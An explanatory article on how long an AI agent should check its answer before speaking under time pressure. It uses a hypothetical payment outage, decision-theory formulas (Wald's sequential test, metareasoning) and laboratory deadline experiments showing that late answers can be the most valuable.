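# The cost of silence when an AI must verify before speaking in time-critical settings

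## What is lost while an AI checks its answer?

AI systems built on large language models can check an answer before giving it by looking up sources, running a test, or handing the draft to a second model or a person. Checking catches mistakes, but it takes time, and in some settings the situation changes and someone decides before the answer arrives.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment service stops responding at 2:04 a.m. At 2:06 the on-call engineer asks an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as search or a command line) which of the evening's three changes broke it. The agent starts comparing error logs with the times of the changes, and its window shows only a cursor. At 2:10 the engineer gives up waiting and starts undoing the newest change, a release of the payment code. This takes five minutes, and nothing else can go live until it finishes. At 2:13 the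 agent correctly identifies the cause as a setting on the server that distributes traffic, but the engineer can't use the answer until the undo finishes at 2:15.

Engineers already use agents to investigate incidents. In *AI Agents for Incident Investigation*, a conference talk about real on-call work, Budichenko (2026) credits agents with shortening investigations but warns of bad advice and wasted time. Most agents face less time pressure. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 66% of deployed agents may take minutes or longer to respond, largely because they do background work that people would do more slowly.

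### The terms

The agent in the scene followed a *verify-first policy*, a rule that an AI system must check an answer against evidence before giving it. The rule is meant to produce a *grounded answer*, one based on sources, measurements or tests that the system has consulted. Such a rule often comes from the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the system and sets its defaults. Here the operator is the shop, and the *user* is the engineer who asks the question.

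Operators can often set the *reasoning effort* too, which is how much a language model works through a problem before it answers. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied models that make decisions for automated laboratories. The main model could answer directly or reason first at low, medium or high effort, and with reasoning on, it still determined how much it reasoned on each request. High effort adds time but does not make an answer grounded, since a model can reason at length without consulting any source.

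*Latency* is the time an answer takes to arrive, measured either from the request or from the event that calls for an answer. The agent's answer came seven minutes after the engineer's question and nine minutes after the failure. Because the starting point changes the figure, Barazandeh and colleagues measured from two points. One was when their software sent the request to the model, and the other was when the laboratory measurement became available. The second measurement also included the time spent preparing the request and holding it back. An operator who reports only the time from the request leaves out part of the delay that customers experience.

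The *decision window* is the period in which an answer can still change what people or machines do. In a laboratory it can close at a fixed moment, as when someone must stop a reaction after 35 seconds, while in an outage it closes when somebody acts. A late answer may be worthless or just less valuable. The agent's answer at 2:13 was too late for the first undo but could still guide the second.

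If no answer arrives in time, the *fallback* takes effect, which is either a preset action or a person's own choice. The engineer's fallback was to undo the newest change. Instead of staying silent, the agent could have offered an *abstention*, an explicit statement that it will not or cannot answer. It could also have given a *provisional answer* at 2:07, labeled as not yet fully checked. The engineer could also have chosen *mitigation*, an action that stops the harm of an incident whether or not anyone knows the cause, such as switching customers to a backup payment provider.

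### What checking consists of, and how long it takes

Retrieving sources can take anywhere from milliseconds to more than a minute. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) reports a median of 15–17 milliseconds for searching a small local store, compared with 0.4–1.1 seconds for one model call. Searching the open web is slower and much less predictable. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds for tool calls in a web-browsing benchmark, but the slowest 5% took about 70 seconds or more. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) reports averages of about 80 seconds for a web search and 40 for Wikipedia. Much of the gap between the two papers probably comes from what counts as one search, because the 80 seconds include following links and reading the linked pages.

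Running a test or a query usually takes seconds. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed coding agents and found that reading a file took under half a second, an average shell command took 4–6 seconds, and tests took the most time. But in at least 85% of the tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and whole tasks averaged roughly 6 to 11 minutes depending on the model. An agent given the same task three times took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so an operator would struggle to promise a user how long such a check will take.

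Having a model review a draft or a claim in a second pass also takes seconds. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to judge whether the references in scientific papers were genuine. Models that answered in a single pass had median times of 1–10 seconds, and one that reasoned first took about 19 seconds. The models had no database to consult in that part of the test. A second pass like this can catch a slip, but it adds no new evidence.

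Getting human approval includes waiting for someone to become available, as well as the time that person takes to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, but these times exclude any wait because the volunteers already had the request in front of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which several agents share one person who is available only now and then, and each question stays pending until that person gets to it. Even for engineers on call to handle outages at Google, the company's guide *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for the most urgent services and 30 for less urgent ones.

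These times tend to add up. Bai and colleagues explain that an agent typically waits for a tool's result before continuing, because everything it writes next depends on that result. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* reports average times that add up to 88 seconds for one web search, one run of code and one round of model feedback, with the search taking 80. The measurements come from different machines and models, so only their order of magnitude carries over to other systems. Still, they show where an agent short of time could save some by dropping a check that is unlikely to change its decision.

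### Why the cost of silence depends on the fallback

An answer can be right and on time, wrong but on time, right but late, or never given. An ordinary accuracy score counts right answers regardless of when they arrive, so it gives the agent full marks for its 2:13 answer.

Barazandeh and colleagues put the clock into the score. Let *s* be the time allowed and *L* the latency. If the answer is valid and *L* ≤ *s*, their system carries it out. Otherwise it carries out the fallback. Late, failed, refused and garbled answers all therefore lead to the same action. The value of an answer is its gain over that action:

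*v* = *Q*(answer) − *Q*(fallback)

Here *Q* is the expected value of an action given the evidence. If an answer misses the deadline, *v* is lost, but *v* is zero when the answer matches the fallback.

In the laboratory task, the model must accept or reject a sample, and the sample is rejected by default if the model doesn't answer in time. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, leaving aside a tiny handling charge. If the measurements make a sample 90% likely to be good, accepting it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and a late answer loses all of that. If the sample is only 30% likely to be good, the model should reject it, so silence loses nothing, while a prompt but wrong "accept" loses 0.4 on average. If the default were to accept instead, silence would lose nothing on the first sample and an average of 0.4 on the second.

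The engineer's fallback was to guess. If she had guessed the traffic setting, the answer at 2:13 would only have confirmed her choice. She guessed wrong, so she could not start the correct undo until 2:15, and the service returned at 2:20. With the right answer by 2:10, the service would have returned at 2:15, so the delay added five minutes to the outage.

The engineer also lost time, which the formula leaves out. Nothing is lost when a preset fallback waits for the deadline, but a person who waits could be doing something else. She spent four minutes watching a cursor when she could have been reading the logs, and an abstention at 2:07 would have given her most of that time back. The loss also depends on whether anyone can reverse the fallback. The shop can restore the payment release once the real cause is known, but a laboratory can't act on a late "accept" if it has already thrown the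 sample away.

### Four things that look like silence

At 2:09 the engineer cannot tell why the window is empty. The agent may still be working. *Core processing and reasoning pipeline optimization*, AWS's guidance for people who build agents, describes a common fault in which a tool call interrupts the reply and users see "partial output followed by silence for several seconds". It recommends showing progress. The agent may also be waiting for a person's approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for that case, in which the system suspends the action and returns an estimated waiting time. The agent can then tell the user that approval is pending and continue with other work.

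The agent may also have abstained. An abstention is explicit by definition, but the software between the model and the user can fail to pass it on. Kim and colleagues also tested their own reference checker, which reached no verdict on 14% of the entries in one set. Their main scoring counted all of these as valid. Anyone who saw only the list of suspect references could not have told which of the remaining entries the checker had judged genuine and which it had been unable to decide.

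The agent may have broken down. In the same project, one model returned errors instead of verdicts for 180 of 831 references. A crashed program and a slow one look alike from outside, so engineers make programs send a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence suggests a failure. A heartbeat shows that the program is running, but not that it is any closer to an answer.

Finally, the agent may have finished checking and have nothing to report. Many monitoring tools raise an alert only when they find a problem, so users can take silence as good news only if they know the check took place. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns one of three verdicts on a proposed action: allowed, violation, or unknown if its record of the earlier steps is incomplete. They kept "unknown" separate so that missing evidence would not be mistaken for evidence of safety. In the configuration they tested,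 however, the system blocks the action for both "unknown" and "violation", so a user who sees only the block cannot tell which verdict caused it.

Waiting may help the engineer if the agent is still working, but it only wastes time if the agent has abstained or crashed. If the agent has cleared all three changes, she should look for the cause elsewhere. People easily confuse these cases.

### The clocks of trading, outages and clinical care

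The time available to check an answer before a decision varies enormously between fields. At the fast end, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, timed races in which automated traders compete to exploit an outdated price first. For hospitals, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) publishes international guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Intravenous Thrombolysis Administration Rate in Patients With Ischemic Stroke* gives benchmarks for treating strokes with clot-dissolving drugs.

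| Setting | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Share taken by an 80-second web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between fast traders | The first trader's message to the exchange | 5–10 millionths of a second (most common length) | Millions of times the whole window |
| Outage of a service with a 99.99% availability target | The failure | About 13 minutes in total per quarter | About 10% |
| Stroke, clot-dissolving drug | Arrival at the hospital | Under 60 minutes | About 2% |
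| Septic shock or probable sepsis, antimicrobial drugs | Recognition | Ideally 1 hour | About 2% |
| Possible sepsis without shock, antimicrobial drugs | First suspicion | 3 hours | Under 1% |

No check described above is fast enough for a trading race. Even searching a local store takes more than a thousand times as long as the race, so any checking has to happen before the price moves. Slower trading decisions leave more time for checking. The data on these races are old, covering 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

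An AI has time for a few checks during an outage, but they use up a downtime allowance shared by every failure in the quarter. Google puts that allowance at 13 minutes. In the invented case, an answer by 2:10 would have kept the outage to 11 minutes, within the target. The late answer extended it to 16 minutes.

Clinical guidelines build time for checks into their treatment windows. The stroke benchmarks call for a brain scan within 25 minutes of arrival, which leaves time to rule out a bleed before giving a drug that would make it worse. For sepsis, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends immediate treatment if the patient is in shock or sepsis is probable. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with drugs within three hours if the concern persists. That amounts to a verify-first policy with a time limit, although the panel rates the certainty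 of the evidence behind these time limits as very low.

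## How long should an agent check before it answers?

An agent should keep checking for as long as the expected gain from a better answer exceeds the harm from the added delay. Statisticians worked out an early form of this rule in the 1940s, and in the 1980s AI researchers adapted it for programs that had to act before they finished reasoning. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires estimates of how accurate the answer would be at each moment, how much harm a minute of delay does, and when somebody else will act without the agent. Language models have so far been poor at estimating their own accuracy and speed.

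### An outage at $2,000 a minute

Suppose an outage costs $2,000 a minute and an agent has to name the fix. A wrong fix adds $40,000. The agent is right 70% of the time if it answers at once, and its accuracy rises to 80%, 86% and 89% after one, two and three minutes of checking. If *p*(*t*) is its accuracy after *t* minutes, the expected cost is

*C*(*t*) = $2,000 × *t* + $40,000 × (1 − *p*(*t*))

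| Minutes of checking | Accuracy | Cost of the delay | Expected cost of a wrong fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 | 80% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 86% | $4,000 | $5,600 | $9,600 |
| 3 | 89% | $6,000 | $4,400 | $10,400 |

The agent should speak after two minutes of checking. The first minute adds ten points of accuracy, worth $4,000, and the second adds six, worth $2,400. Each is worth more than the $2,000 a minute costs. The third minute adds only three points, worth $1,200. The agent doesn't need to time this exactly, since speaking a minute early costs only $400 more.

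How long the agent should check depends heavily on the cost of a wrong fix. If a wrong fix costs $400,000, perhaps because it overwrites customer records, the third minute of checking cuts the expected cost of mistakes by $12,000, and the total falls from $60,000 at two minutes to $50,000 at three. The third minute is worthwhile if a wrong fix costs more than about $67,000.

An agent can check less before suggesting a fix that is easy to undo. In the hypothetical payment outage, the engineer spent five minutes undoing the wrong change, which cost $10,000 at $2,000 a minute. If a wrong fix costs $10,000 instead of $40,000, answering at once costs $3,000, and checking for a minute first raises the total to $4,000. Answering immediately is cheaper whenever a wrong fix costs less than $20,000, or ten minutes of outage. Trying a reversible fix also produces evidence, because the service either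 recovers or stays down, and this may show whether the fix is right sooner than reading more logs would. But trying a fix first only works if the engineer can quickly see that it has failed and if undoing it restores the earlier state, which is impossible after a restart that wipes the error logs.

Suppose a wrong fix again costs $40,000, but the engineer will stop waiting at 90 seconds and choose a fix herself, with a 60% chance of being right. An agent that plans to speak at minute two will be too late. The delay will have cost $3,000 by then, and her 40% chance of error adds an expected $16,000. The expected cost of waiting for minute two is therefore $19,000, compared with $10,000 for speaking at minute one.

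The agent should speak early even if she will probably keep waiting. Staying silent until minute two saves $400 if she waits and loses $9,000 if she acts first, so it pays only if the chance of that is below about 4%.

### Wald and the cost of one more observation

The statistical form of the rule began with naval gunnery. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs in paired firings to find out which was better. As Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred that the rest were unnecessary. Two wartime analysts, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, couldn't solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

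The solution, which Wald (1945) published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, was to fix how strong the evidence must be instead of how much of it to collect. Suppose there are two possible explanations, P and Q. After each observation the tester computes the likelihood ratio:

*r* = (probability of the evidence so far if Q is true) ÷ (probability of the same evidence if P is true)

The tester chooses P as soon as *r* falls to a lower threshold *A*, chooses Q as soon as *r* reaches an upper threshold *B*, and otherwise takes another observation. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the chance of wrongly choosing Q is then at most 1/*B*, and the chance of wrongly choosing P is at most *A*.

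In the payment outage, P could be the new release and Q the traffic setting. Suppose each log entry points to the true cause two times out of three, so it either doubles *r* or halves it. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, a test with a fixed number of entries needs 23. A sequential test that stops when one cause leads by five entries meets the same standard with about 14 on average. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true.

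The proof assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's evidence often isn't. Ten copies of one error message are closer to one observation than to ten. The same applies when an agent runs one test command three or more times in a row, as some coding agents in the previous section did. An agent that counted every repeat as new evidence would stop checking too early and be too sure of its answer.

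The cost of delay enters when the tester chooses the thresholds. In Coleman's version, *p* is the probability that the first explanation is true, *L*₀ is the loss from wrongly accepting it, *L*₁ is the loss from wrongly rejecting it, and *c* is the cost of one more observation. The lowest expected loss the tester can achieve is

*J*(*p*) = min { (1 − *p*)*L*₀, *p* *L*₁, *c* + E[*J*(*p*′)] }

where *p*′ is the probability after the next observation. The three terms are the expected losses from accepting the first explanation now, rejecting it now, and looking again. In Coleman's numerical example, with both losses set at 2 and each observation costing 0.2, it pays to keep looking while *p* is between 0.35 and 0.57. Doubling the cost of an observation narrows that range to between 0.41 and 0.54, so the tester decides sooner.

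The formula leaves out the cost of earlier observations because, as the MIT notes explain, that money is already lost and has no bearing on whether the next observation is worth taking. If the outage has cost $4,000 after two minutes of checking, that loss is not a reason for the agent to stop or to keep checking.

### Programs that weigh their own thinking time

*The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) gives an example of the same problem in early medical AI. MYCIN, a program that advised on infectious diseases, in effect verified before answering, with no time limit. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, although a physician often has to act on early signs of bacterial growth.

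Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, studied how a program could weigh such delays for itself. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing and nobody treats her, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she doesn't need the ventilator, doctors may take a long time to wean her off it, and she could die of pneumonia in the meantime. Both errors are hard to reverse, so either waiting or acting too soon can harm her.

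The program compares acting now with thinking for a further time *t*. Horvitz and colleagues call the difference the expected value of computation, or EVC. In its simplest form it is

EVC(*t*) = (expected value of the decision after thinking for *t* − value of the best decision now) − cost of delaying by *t*

The program should act once the EVC is zero or less for every *t*. In this example, the expected harm from delay depends on the probability of lung failure, because waiting harms the patient only if her lungs are failing. A minute's delay at an 80% probability therefore does eight times as much expected harm as a minute's delay at 10%.

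The program also doesn't have to finish its calculation, because the ventilator decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. As the program worked through a network of 37 linked medical variables, it narrowed the range in which the final probability had to lie. Once the whole range was on one side of the threshold, further calculation couldn't change the advice. In a typical case the range halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. One way of dividing up the full calculation produced 144 parts, which at 12 seconds each would have taken nearly half an hour. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that the range could clear the threshold well before the program had a final figure.

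*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, an older paper that went online in 2021, works out the best stopping time for a case with steadily diminishing returns. Let the value of the answer after time *t* be 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), where *k* is the speed of improvement, and let each unit of time cost *c*. The net value peaks when the next moment of work gains exactly what it costs:

*t** = (1/*k*) ln(*k*/*c*)

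If delay is twice as harmful, the best checking time is shorter by (ln 2)/*k*, the time the program needs to halve the remaining shortfall. A program that halves the shortfall every 36 seconds should then stop 36 seconds sooner. So a large error in estimating the harm of delay may change the stopping time only modestly. The paper also counts the time spent deciding when to stop against the program, and on an easy problem that time could cancel out whatever the planning saves.

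In 1991 Russell and Wefald generalized the idea under the name rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge give their formula for the net value of a computation *S* as

*V*(*S*) = [*U*(*α*ₛ) − *U*(*α*)] − *TC*(|*S*|)

Here *α* is the action the agent would take now, *α*ₛ is the action it would take after the computation, *U* is the value of an action, and *TC* is the value lost because the computation takes time. The agent keeps performing whichever computation has the highest expected net value until none has a positive one, then carries out *α*.

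An agent can use this to choose among checks as well as to decide when to stop. At $2,000 a minute, an 80-second web search costs about $2,700, so with $40,000 at stake it has to add nearly seven percentage points of accuracy to pay for itself. A five-second shell command costs about $170 and needs to add less than half a point. A check that can't change the agent's choice has no value under the formula, as Liu (1999) points out in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book.

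Evaluating every possible sequence of checks would take too long, so Russell and Wefald judged each check as if the agent had to act immediately after it. This can make an agent stop too soon. *Learning to select computations* (2017) models an agent that gathers evidence for one of two outcomes, with a fixed penalty for each piece, and then predicts the outcome. Suppose the agent starts with no view and the first piece favors one outcome. The second will either agree or produce a tie, so that piece alone can't improve the prediction. But the second and third together raise the chance of a correct prediction from 67% to 70%, which makes them worth gathering if the penalty is small enough.

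*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that if looking one step ahead favors another computation, so does the full analysis, which means the shortcut never makes an agent check for too long. The paper also proves that under the best policy, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the outage example, an agent that knew the right fix from the start would save an average of $12,000 by avoiding mistakes. Dividing by $2,000 a minute gives six minutes, which an operator could use as a rough time limit without knowing how fast the agent improves.

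### Anytime algorithms

The outage example assumes that the agent has an answer ready at every minute, which is what an *anytime algorithm* is built to provide. According to Schut and Wooldridge, such an algorithm returns an answer whenever someone stops it, improves its answers predictably with time, and can pause and resume with almost no overhead. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed their use in fields where finding the best possible answer takes more computing than is practical or worthwhile.

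One early example is a robot courier that must deliver packages to several locations. It can start with any route and keep making changes that shorten it. If someone interrupts it after a second, it still has a complete route, though perhaps a long one. Its designers run the procedure many times and record the average route quality after each amount of time. The resulting curve is called a *performance profile*. The accuracy column in the outage table is a small performance profile.

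The profile lets a program divide its time between tasks. A method that Schut and Wooldridge attribute to Boddy and Dean works backward from the last deadline, because thinking about an event is useless once it has happened. The method gives each slice of time to the task whose result would improve most. A second version uses the probabilities of different times when the program doesn't know when an event will occur, as when an agent's user might lose patience at any moment.

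A language model agent isn't automatically an anytime algorithm. Fifty seconds into an 80-second web search, it has no new information, and it can offer its earlier best guess only if its operator designed it to keep one. More work also doesn't always improve its answers. When Barazandeh and colleagues tested the model Claude Haiku 5.5 without deadlines, letting it reason at low effort greatly improved its decisions, but they detected no further gain at medium or high effort. The slowest 1% of responses took at least 14.2 seconds at high effort, up from at least 8.6. An operator who chose high effort would mostly have added delay, so it makes sense to measure an agent's performance profile before setting its reasoning effort.

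### Can language models supply the numbers?

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses Russell and Wefald's idea to train language models to stop reasoning when no further step is worth taking. To apply this rule during an incident, an agent needs to judge its own accuracy, which agents tend to overrate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

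An overconfident agent can still stop at the right time, because the rule depends on how much checking improves accuracy. If the agent in the outage overestimated its accuracy by ten percentage points at every stage, it would still stop at two minutes. Overconfidence does harm when the agent thinks it has little left to learn. An agent that believes it is 95% accurate from the start would expect checking to save at most 5% of $40,000, or $2,000, which is what one minute costs. It would answer at once, at an expected cost of $12,000 instead of $9,600.

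Asking the agent to review its work may not correct this. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates of success made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterward, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The estimates came closest to actual success rates when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. So an operator who wants an agent to judge whether it can stop should probably ask it to look for errors in its answer.

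Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state, at each step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. The training method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so the results can be used to check its estimates without further runs. The paper reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure in several environments. The stopping rule also depends on how much another minute would raise the probability of success. An operator can estimate this from past incidents by recording what the agent would have answered after one, two and three minutes.

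Models are also bad at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated the time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. In tasks with several steps, the errors reached a factor of five to ten. The models also could not reliably predict which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5, a 2025 model, was right on only 18% of pairs in which the task that sounded harder was quicker. Garikaparthi attributes this to training on text, which teaches models how long tasks take people but gives them no experience of their own speed.

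In the outage, an agent that overestimated by a factor of five would expect a one-minute check to take five minutes and cost $10,000. The check is worth $4,000, so the agent would skip it and answer at once. Newer models may estimate better, and software can largely remove the problem by giving the agent a clock and a record of how long its tools usually take. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, points out that the transcript of their run already contains the information they need.

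Keeping to a time limit is a different skill from knowing when to stop. According to *AgentTime*, one recent project gives models a time limit in seconds and rewards them for using all of it. That may be a good way to teach them to track time, but in the outage, an agent trained this way and given three minutes would work for all three, even though the third minute does more harm than good.

Finally, the agent must estimate when somebody else will act. The closest evidence concerns deadlines stated in the task. In the same test, Barazandeh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 how long each action would take and when work had to end, but left it to work out whether there was time for another measurement. When the model answered without reasoning first, its decisions fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.268, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. Requests to continue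 when it should have accepted the sample accounted for 0.189 of that shortfall, and reasoning first cut this part to 0.043. The model could therefore work out that it had run out of time, but it often needed extra time to reason.

How long an engineer will wait is harder to infer than a written deadline, because nobody puts it in the prompt. The agent could ask her how long she can wait, or the operator could supply figures from earlier outages. A rough estimate would be enough in the example, because the agent only needs to know whether the chance that she acts before minute two is above or below 4%.

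## Are the late answers the valuable ones?

The outage table in the previous section gave one accuracy for each minute of checking, averaged over all incidents. But an agent may take longest on the incidents where its help is worth most, and a deadline would then discard its most valuable answers. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with simulated laboratory samples. With a 2.1-second deadline, one model's late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones. The pattern was weaker or absent in other models, and its effect depended on the fallback.

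### Why multiplying two averages goes wrong

An operator might estimate an agent's worth under a deadline by multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer. If an agent answers 100 questions with an average gain of 0.2 over the fallback, and half the answers arrive in time, the estimated gain is 0.1 per question.

Now suppose the 50 on-time answers gained 0.05 each and the 50 late ones would have gained 0.35 each. The average is still 0.2, but the on-time answers gained only 2.5 in total, or 0.025 per question. That is a quarter of the 0.1 we get by multiplying the average gain by the share of answers that arrive on time.

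To get the general formula, let *π* be the share of answers that are valid, meaning that they are well formed and name an available action. Among valid answers, let *T* be 1 if an answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v* be its gain over the fallback, as before. The product of the averages is *π* E[*T*] E[*v*]. The gain the agent actually delivers is *π* E[*Tv*], because a late answer contributes nothing. The error is

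*B* = *π* E[*T*] E[*v*] − *π* E[*Tv*] = −*π* Cov(*T*, *v*)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. If valuable answers tend to be late, the covariance is negative, so *B* is positive and the product of the averages is too high.

A second form is easier to use. Let *t* be the on-time share of valid answers, and let *v*ₒₙ and *v*ₗₐₜₑ be the average gains of on-time and late ones. Then E[*v*] = *t* *v*ₒₙ + (1 − *t*)*v*ₗₐₜₑ and E[*Tv*] = *t* *v*ₒₙ, so

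*B* = *π* *t*(1 − *t*)(*v*ₗₐₜₑ − *v*ₒₙ)

In the example, 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero if every answer is on time or every answer is late. For a given difference in value, the error is largest when half the answers are late.

### A laboratory with a known best choice

Measuring *v* requires knowing how good each option was, which is rarely possible in real incidents. Barazandeh and colleagues therefore simulated two processes, drawing optical fiber and making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. Each sample has one of 42 equally likely hidden states that determine its quality, and the model receives one, three or five noisy measurements. Because the simulation fixes the states and the noise, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability *p* that a sample is good. With the payoffs given earlier, accepting the sample is worth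 2*p* − 1 on average, and rejecting it, which is the fallback, is worth 0.

Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected one sample with *p* = 0.9998 when it answered directly, in 0.9 seconds. When it reasoned first, it accepted the sample but took 3.7 seconds, which exceeded the 2.1-second limit, so the system still rejected the sample. With a 60-second limit, the model accepted it on a fresh attempt after 5.2 seconds.

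When time didn't count, reasoning at low effort cut Haiku's regret (its average shortfall from the best possible decision) from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Higher effort levels added latency without a detected gain, and any further change in regret was probably no larger than about 0.02. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns in every model family it covers with several effort levels, and in some cases maximum effort lowered accuracy.

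In a test on 600 new samples, shortening the deadline from 60 seconds to 2.1 cut the advantage of reasoning over direct answers from 0.123 per decision to 0.005. A six-second deadline was long enough to keep most of the advantage. In another test, the clock started at the measurement instead of the request, which typically added 4.6 seconds because the software spaced out its requests. At least 96.5% of answers in each mode then missed the 2.1-second deadline, and reasoning had no advantage.

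These tasks are much simpler than running a laboratory. Each ends in a single decision, and an exact calculation gives a better answer than any language model can. On 240 other samples, even the crude rule of accepting only when *p* was at least 0.98 did better than Haiku reasoning at medium effort, with a regret of 0.037 compared with 0.054. The experiments can show how value and timing vary together, but not how much a real laboratory would gain from a model.

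### What the deadline discarded

In the deadline tests, Haiku produced a new answer for each time limit, so the answers may have changed from one limit to the next. For their main test, Barazandeh and colleagues allowed 60 seconds and collected one direct and one reasoned answer for each of 1,200 new samples. They then worked out which answers would have met shorter deadlines.

With a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of the reasoned answers were on time. These gained an average of 0.05 over rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have gained 0.25. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain across all reasoned answers gives an expected gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was only 0.023.

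The reason becomes clearer when the answers are sorted by how much the model reasoned, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time:

| Reasoning tokens | Answers | Accepted the sample | Average gain | On time at 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 9% | 0.049 | 96.7% |
| 1–150 | 206 | 1% | 0.015 | 10.2% |
| 151–400 | 306 | 29% | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 63% | 0.526 | 0% |

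Most of the quick answers rejected the sample, which the fallback would have done anyway. Acceptances took a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 2.0 for rejections. An agent diagnosing an outage might behave similarly. It could quickly identify the newest change when that is the cause, which the engineer would have guessed, but take longer to find an unexpected cause.

Harder decisions could explain part of this, since they may take longer and leave more to gain. But among samples with *p* similarly close to 50%, late answers still gained 0.19 more on average. The data can't show whether the extra reasoning caused the higher gains.

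The main test also accounted for differences between samples by comparing answers within 12 groups that shared a task, a number of measurements and a collection batch. This reduced the predicted gain from reasoning to 0.047, still about twice the actual gain of 0.023. For direct answers, 96% of which were on time, the prediction was almost exact. Multiplying the averages therefore overstated the advantage of reasoning by 0.0241 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317).

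To find that interval, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of decisions from their data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the overestimate for each. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results and excludes zero, so chance in which samples were drawn is unlikely to explain the overestimate. In experiments with several planned tests, they used wider intervals, up to 98.75%, because running more tests makes a false finding more likely.

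A repeat on 300 new decisions gave an overestimate of 0.0191, with an interval of 0.0039 to 0.0341. This interval is wider than the first run's because there were fewer decisions, but it also excludes zero. Late answers were again worth more, at 0.21 compared with 0.07. It remains unclear which mode is better at 2.1 seconds, because direct answers delivered 0.025 more per decision in the first run, while reasoning delivered 0.025 more in the second, with an interval that included zero.

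### When slow answers are worth less

Other research seems to point the opposite way. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in nearly every model it tested. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and right ones fewer than 3,000. The difficulty of the problems could explain this too, but *Re²* (2026) compared 128 answers to each problem and still found that shorter reasoning was typically more likely to be right. Long answers often began with a mistake from which the model didn't recover.

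These papers measure whether an answer is correct, whereas the formula uses how much it improves on the fallback. Suppose the fallback is right in 95% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. Quick answers that are right in 97% of easy cases add only 2 percentage points, while slow answers that are right in 60% of hard cases add 50. Late answers can therefore be less reliable than early ones but more valuable. But if an agent is slow because it is confused, and its late answers are no better than the fallback, a deadline does little harm.

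The results also depend on the fallback. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted every sample whose answer was late. An answer could then add value only by rejecting a bad sample, and rejections tended to arrive sooner. At deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds, multiplying the averages now understated the advantage of reasoning in both the main run and the repeat. At 2.1 seconds, the two runs disagreed. Lateness also did far more harm. In the main run, reasoning delivered 0.222 less value per decision than direct answers, compared with 0.025 less under the safe fallback.

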